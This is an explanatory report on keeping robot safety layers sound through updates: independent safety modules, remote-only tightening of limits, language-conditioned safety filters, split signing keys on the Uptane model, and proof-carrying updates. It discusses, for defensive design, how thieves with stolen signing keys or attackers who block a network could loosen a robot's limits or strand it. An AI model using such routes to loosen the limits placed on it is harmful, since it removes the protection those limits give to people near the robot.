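Every module adds code that can contain mistakes and needs maintenance. Negri's targets allow for some mistakes, requiring at least 95% of the supervisor's interventions to work and the rate of new hazards to stay below 2%. If that rate is per intervention, a fleet with 1,000 interventions a day could create almost 20 new hazards daily and still meet the target.

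Extra modules help most when they fail independently. Two gates that each miss 10% of dangerous plans will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they always miss the same plans. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gates built on large pretrained models may miss the same plans, because models from different companies may share training data.

Needless stops also add up across modules. If each of five modules wrongly blocks 5% of safe plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about 23%. Kim and colleagues recommend coordinating the gates, so that the decision gate approves a risky plan if the action gate can keep the required distance. This would reduce needless stops, but it makes the gates depend on each other. A maker who updates one then has to retest both, which removes part of the benefit of separate modules. If owners can update five modules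 separately and two versions of each are in use, the fleet can contain 32 combinations.

The case for using separate modules is therefore strong when a geometric core with its own sensors sits beneath a learned outer layer, because the two have little in common. The case for adding a third or fourth learned module is much weaker.

### Tightening limits remotely and loosening them in person

A maker can also let remote updates tighten limits but not loosen them. The robot compares each limit sent over the network with the current one and rejects the new one if it is looser. To loosen a limit, someone has to turn a key or press a button on the robot.

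If remote updates could lower an arm's speed limit but not raise it, a thief with the maker's signing key could not remotely raise the limit on any arm. The maker could still respond quickly to a newly discovered flaw by slowing the whole fleet until it had a fix.

A robot can easily check that a new speed cap or map of forbidden areas is at least as strict as the old one. The check is much harder for a program or a neural network, because the robot would have to establish that the new version never permits anything the old one blocked. Even for simple numbers, a stricter limit isn't always safer. Lowering an arm's force limit reduces the harm if the arm hits somebody but may also make it drop a heavy box, and a humanoid with too little leg torque will fall.

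Stopping robots can be dangerous too. A maker that suspects a flaw might remotely set the speed cap to zero, which would stop every robot where it is, including one in a doorway. If a fire then breaks out, that robot blocks the exit, and somebody has to stand beside it with a key before it can move. An attacker could cause this deliberately. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat and power plant did something similar when they stopped three controllers and locked the operators out with a password.

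Negri's analysis links the hazard of a robot being "unable to move" to injury, damage and downtime, but it links a needlessly long stop only to downtime. The example of the robot in the doorway shows that this treatment of long stops is too lenient.

A maker has several ways to deal with the doorway:

- **A frozen minimum.** The network can lower the speed cap to 0.3 m/s but no further. A robot that needs to travel 1 metre to clear the doorway can then do so in about 3.3 seconds. The maker gives up the ability to stop a dangerous robot by this route.
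- **Parking before stopping.** The robot drives to a clear space and then stops. This depends on its navigation software, which may be the part with the flaw.
- **An expiry time.** The old limits return after a day unless the maker renews the restriction. An attacker who blocks the network can then wait for the robot to loosen its own limits.
- **A mechanical brake release.** Anybody can release the wheels and push the robot aside.

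The brake release is the best choice for a small wheeled robot because it needs neither a network nor working software. It would be much less useful on a heavily loaded machine, and useless on a humanoid that has to balance.

### Limits that users add in words

Some limits depend on what people want in a particular room, so a maker cannot set them at the factory. Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a person tell a wheeled robot, for example, to "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model draws a box around that area in the camera image, and the software uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor. If *F* is the set of forbidden places and *B* is the new box, the robot updates its map to

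*F*<sub>new</sub> = *F*<sub>old</sub> ∪ *B*.

The robot then recalculates its safety filter, starting from the previous solution to save time. The researchers tried this on a physical robot and in simulated homes, where the robot had to avoid an exercise mat or an expensive rug.

The update can only add forbidden places, so a misunderstood instruction cannot reopen a staircase that the original map had closed. However, the robot will keep avoiding a taped-off area after somebody takes the tape down, unless the maker provides a way to reset the map. Enough instructions could leave it with nowhere to go. A new limit can also arrive too late. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that needs 0.525 metres to stop cannot avoid a rug that somebody declares forbidden when the robot is 0.4 metres from it.

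In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for a robot arm that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network takes the camera images, the instruction and the proposed command, and estimates whether the arm can still obey the instruction after carrying out the command. If the estimate is too low, the filter searches for a similar command that passes. The researchers tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task, once with cameras and once with the exact positions of all objects.

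| Task and result | No filter | Filter with cameras | Filter with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: tasks completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |

These collision rates are far too high for a safety layer, and the filter also prevented most of the wiping. Exact positions did not reduce collisions in the block task, so poor vision doesn't fully explain the results. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee the arm will obey an instruction.

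The filter did respond to the words in the instruction. In a separate test with the block task, the arm was steered towards one of two objects. It touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, those figures were 52% and 60%, so much of the difference disappeared.

Unlike the wheeled robot's map, this filter lets an instruction loosen a limit. If a user shortens the instruction to "avoid the milk box", the wine bottle loses its protection. A maker should therefore keep a frozen core below such a filter. The filter also gets its input from the vision-language part of π0.5, the policy used in many of the earlier filter experiments. If π0.5 also runs the robot, updating it could disturb the filter unless the robot keeps a separate copy of the old network.

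Training a filter for more complicated instructions requires a way to label failures, such as a spilled drink. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models on images of failures and safe scenes. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures, and two models labelled every image safe. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained with a model that misses over 40% of failures would learn to permit them.

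### Splitting the signing keys

If a maker signs everything with one key, anyone who steals the key can compromise every device that trusts it, according to The Update Framework, a project for securing software updates. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapted that project's methods to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers.

A car under this scheme gets its instructions from two servers. The Director server chooses which software each car should install. It has to respond to cars automatically, so most of its keys are online. The Image server lists all approved software, and people sign its most important records with keys kept offline. A computer in the car that performs full verification installs a file only if the signed records from both servers agree. Computers too limited for this perform partial verification, which checks only the Director's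 records.

The most powerful keys belong to the root role, which can replace all the others. Uptane's deployment guidance suggests giving eight administrators one root key each and requiring five signatures. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting five or more is about one in 65,000. The company can also lose three keys and still operate. The protection is weaker if all eight people store their keys in the same building, because the thefts are then unlikely to be independent.

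| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What still stops the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One root key | Nothing with that key alone | Four more root signatures |
| The Director's online keys | Order cars to install genuine programs that don't work together | Full verification rejects malicious software |
| The Director's keys and control of the computer that distributes updates inside the car | Put malicious software on computers with partial verification | Full verification still protects the other computers |
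| One supplier's key, where one signature is enough | Sign malicious software for that supplier's parts | The attacker must also compromise both servers |

A robot maker could use the same roles to separate the policy from the safety layer. The team that trains policies would hold a key that works only for policy files, while a safety-layer update would need signatures from several keys kept offline. Anyone who stole the policy key could then replace the policy but not the layer that limits it. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for safety-critical computers. If a computer can perform neither full nor partial verification, they advise against updating it remotely and would require proof that someone is physically present. A very small safety controller might have this limitation.

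Uptane also eases the conflict between rolling back to old software and enforcing a minimum version number. Each file has a release counter that serves as this minimum, and the guidance recommends raising it only when going back would be dangerous, for example because the older version has a known security flaw. This lets the maker undo ordinary updates.

Recovering from a serious key theft is slow. The root role can replace stolen keys over the network, but Uptane recommends that owners also take their cars to a dealer, because the maker cannot be sure that a compromised computer will accept a genuine repair. For a robot fleet, technicians would have to visit every site.

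Split keys do not protect against a mistake that all the signatories approve. The people responsible for Volvo's brake software would presumably have signed it under any scheme. Kuppusamy and colleagues also exclude attacks on a supplier's build systems, so malware inserted there before signing, as prosecutors allege happened with Havex, could pass every check. If all the roles use the same signature algorithm, anyone who breaks it can forge all their signatures.

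Split keys are the most mature of these designs. FoundriesFactory, a commercial platform for updating devices, divides signing among several roles and lets customers replace a compromised key, according to *Offline Factory TUF Keys*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published compatible draft advice in May 2026. It calls for protected signing keys, traceable approval of releases and a secure way to return to older software, according to IBF Solutions' *Secure update mechanisms according to ENISA*. For industrial equipment, IBF's summary favours controlled installation over fully automatic updates.

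### Updates that carry a proof

A mathematical proof, unlike a signature, could show that an update preserves a particular safety property even if the maker's servers were compromised. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) developed "verification-preserving model updates", which change a controller and its proof together.

One design starts with equations for how the machine moves, a control program and a proof that the program keeps the machine safe. An update changes the equations or the program and must produce a new proof, which a theorem prover checks. In the simplest example, a car must keep its distance from an obstacle above *v*²/(2*B*), where *v* is its speed and *B* its braking deceleration. Once engineers measure *B*, the update inserts that value into both the program and the proof.

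This method could solve the problem of the warehouse robot that learned to carry heavier boxes. Its frozen layer assumed braking at 3 m/s², but a loaded robot could manage only 2 m/s². The maker could send a new braking figure with a proof that the revised layer stops the robot in time. A small frozen proof checker on the robot could reject any safety-layer update without a valid proof. Checking proofs on the robot would extend the 2019 work, which makes most of its changes at the design stage because new models and proofs take considerable computing time.

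The proof would still depend on the measured value. If the maker wrongly entered 3 m/s² for the loaded robot, the checker would accept a proof that is valid for that value but doesn't apply to the actual robot.

Fulton and Platzer reduce this risk by using several models at once. Their method permits only commands that are safe under every remaining model, and discards any model that the robot's movements contradict. They prove that the robot stays safe if one of the original models is accurate. The warehouse robot could start with one model for each braking figure and allow the longer stopping distance, 0.71 metres. If a braking test with no load showed 3 m/s², the robot could discard the cautious model and allow only 0.525 metres.

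But if the robot then picked up a heavy box, it would already have discarded the model it now needed. It would have to restore both models whenever its load changed. The problem is worse if none of the models fit. Taken literally, the basic algorithm then permits every command, because no models remain to rule any out. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that one model is accurate, but a maker would need to add a rule that stops the robot when its last model fails. The researchers tested their method in simulations, including one of adaptive cruise control, where it avoided all safety violations.

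These proofs concern the control program and the limits on what a policy may do. Later researchers have tried to prove properties of a neural network's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate a region around a model's current weights in which every set of weights still meets a chosen requirement. For example, if a weight is 0.8 and the region allows it to vary by 0.1, but retraining would move it to 0.95, the method sets it to 0.9. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the maker uses for the update. The researchers tested the method on tasks such as image classification and hate speech detection.

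*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the idea to policies that choose actions. The method lists every situation in which some action is unsafe, calculates a region of weights with which the policy always chooses a safe action in those situations, and keeps the policy inside that region during retraining. In one test, the researchers trained a policy to cross a frozen lake, represented by a four-by-four grid, without falling into holes. They then retrained it on a lake with the holes in other places and tested it again on the original.

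| Retraining method | Original lake, runs without a fall | Original lake, runs that reached the goal | New lake, runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

This directly addresses the regressions that retraining can cause. A robot could check such an update itself by comparing each new weight with two stored numbers, without analyzing the policy. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the original task but did slightly less well on the new one, because the permitted region may not contain the best policy for the new task.

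The guarantee covers only the original task, so a policy that remains safe on the old lake can still lead the agent into a hole on the new one. It also requires a finite list of situations. That list is short for a grid of 16 squares, but nobody can list every image a warehouse robot's cameras might record. For now, a maker could use the method to protect a few simple behaviours, but would still need a separate safety layer for everything else the robot does.
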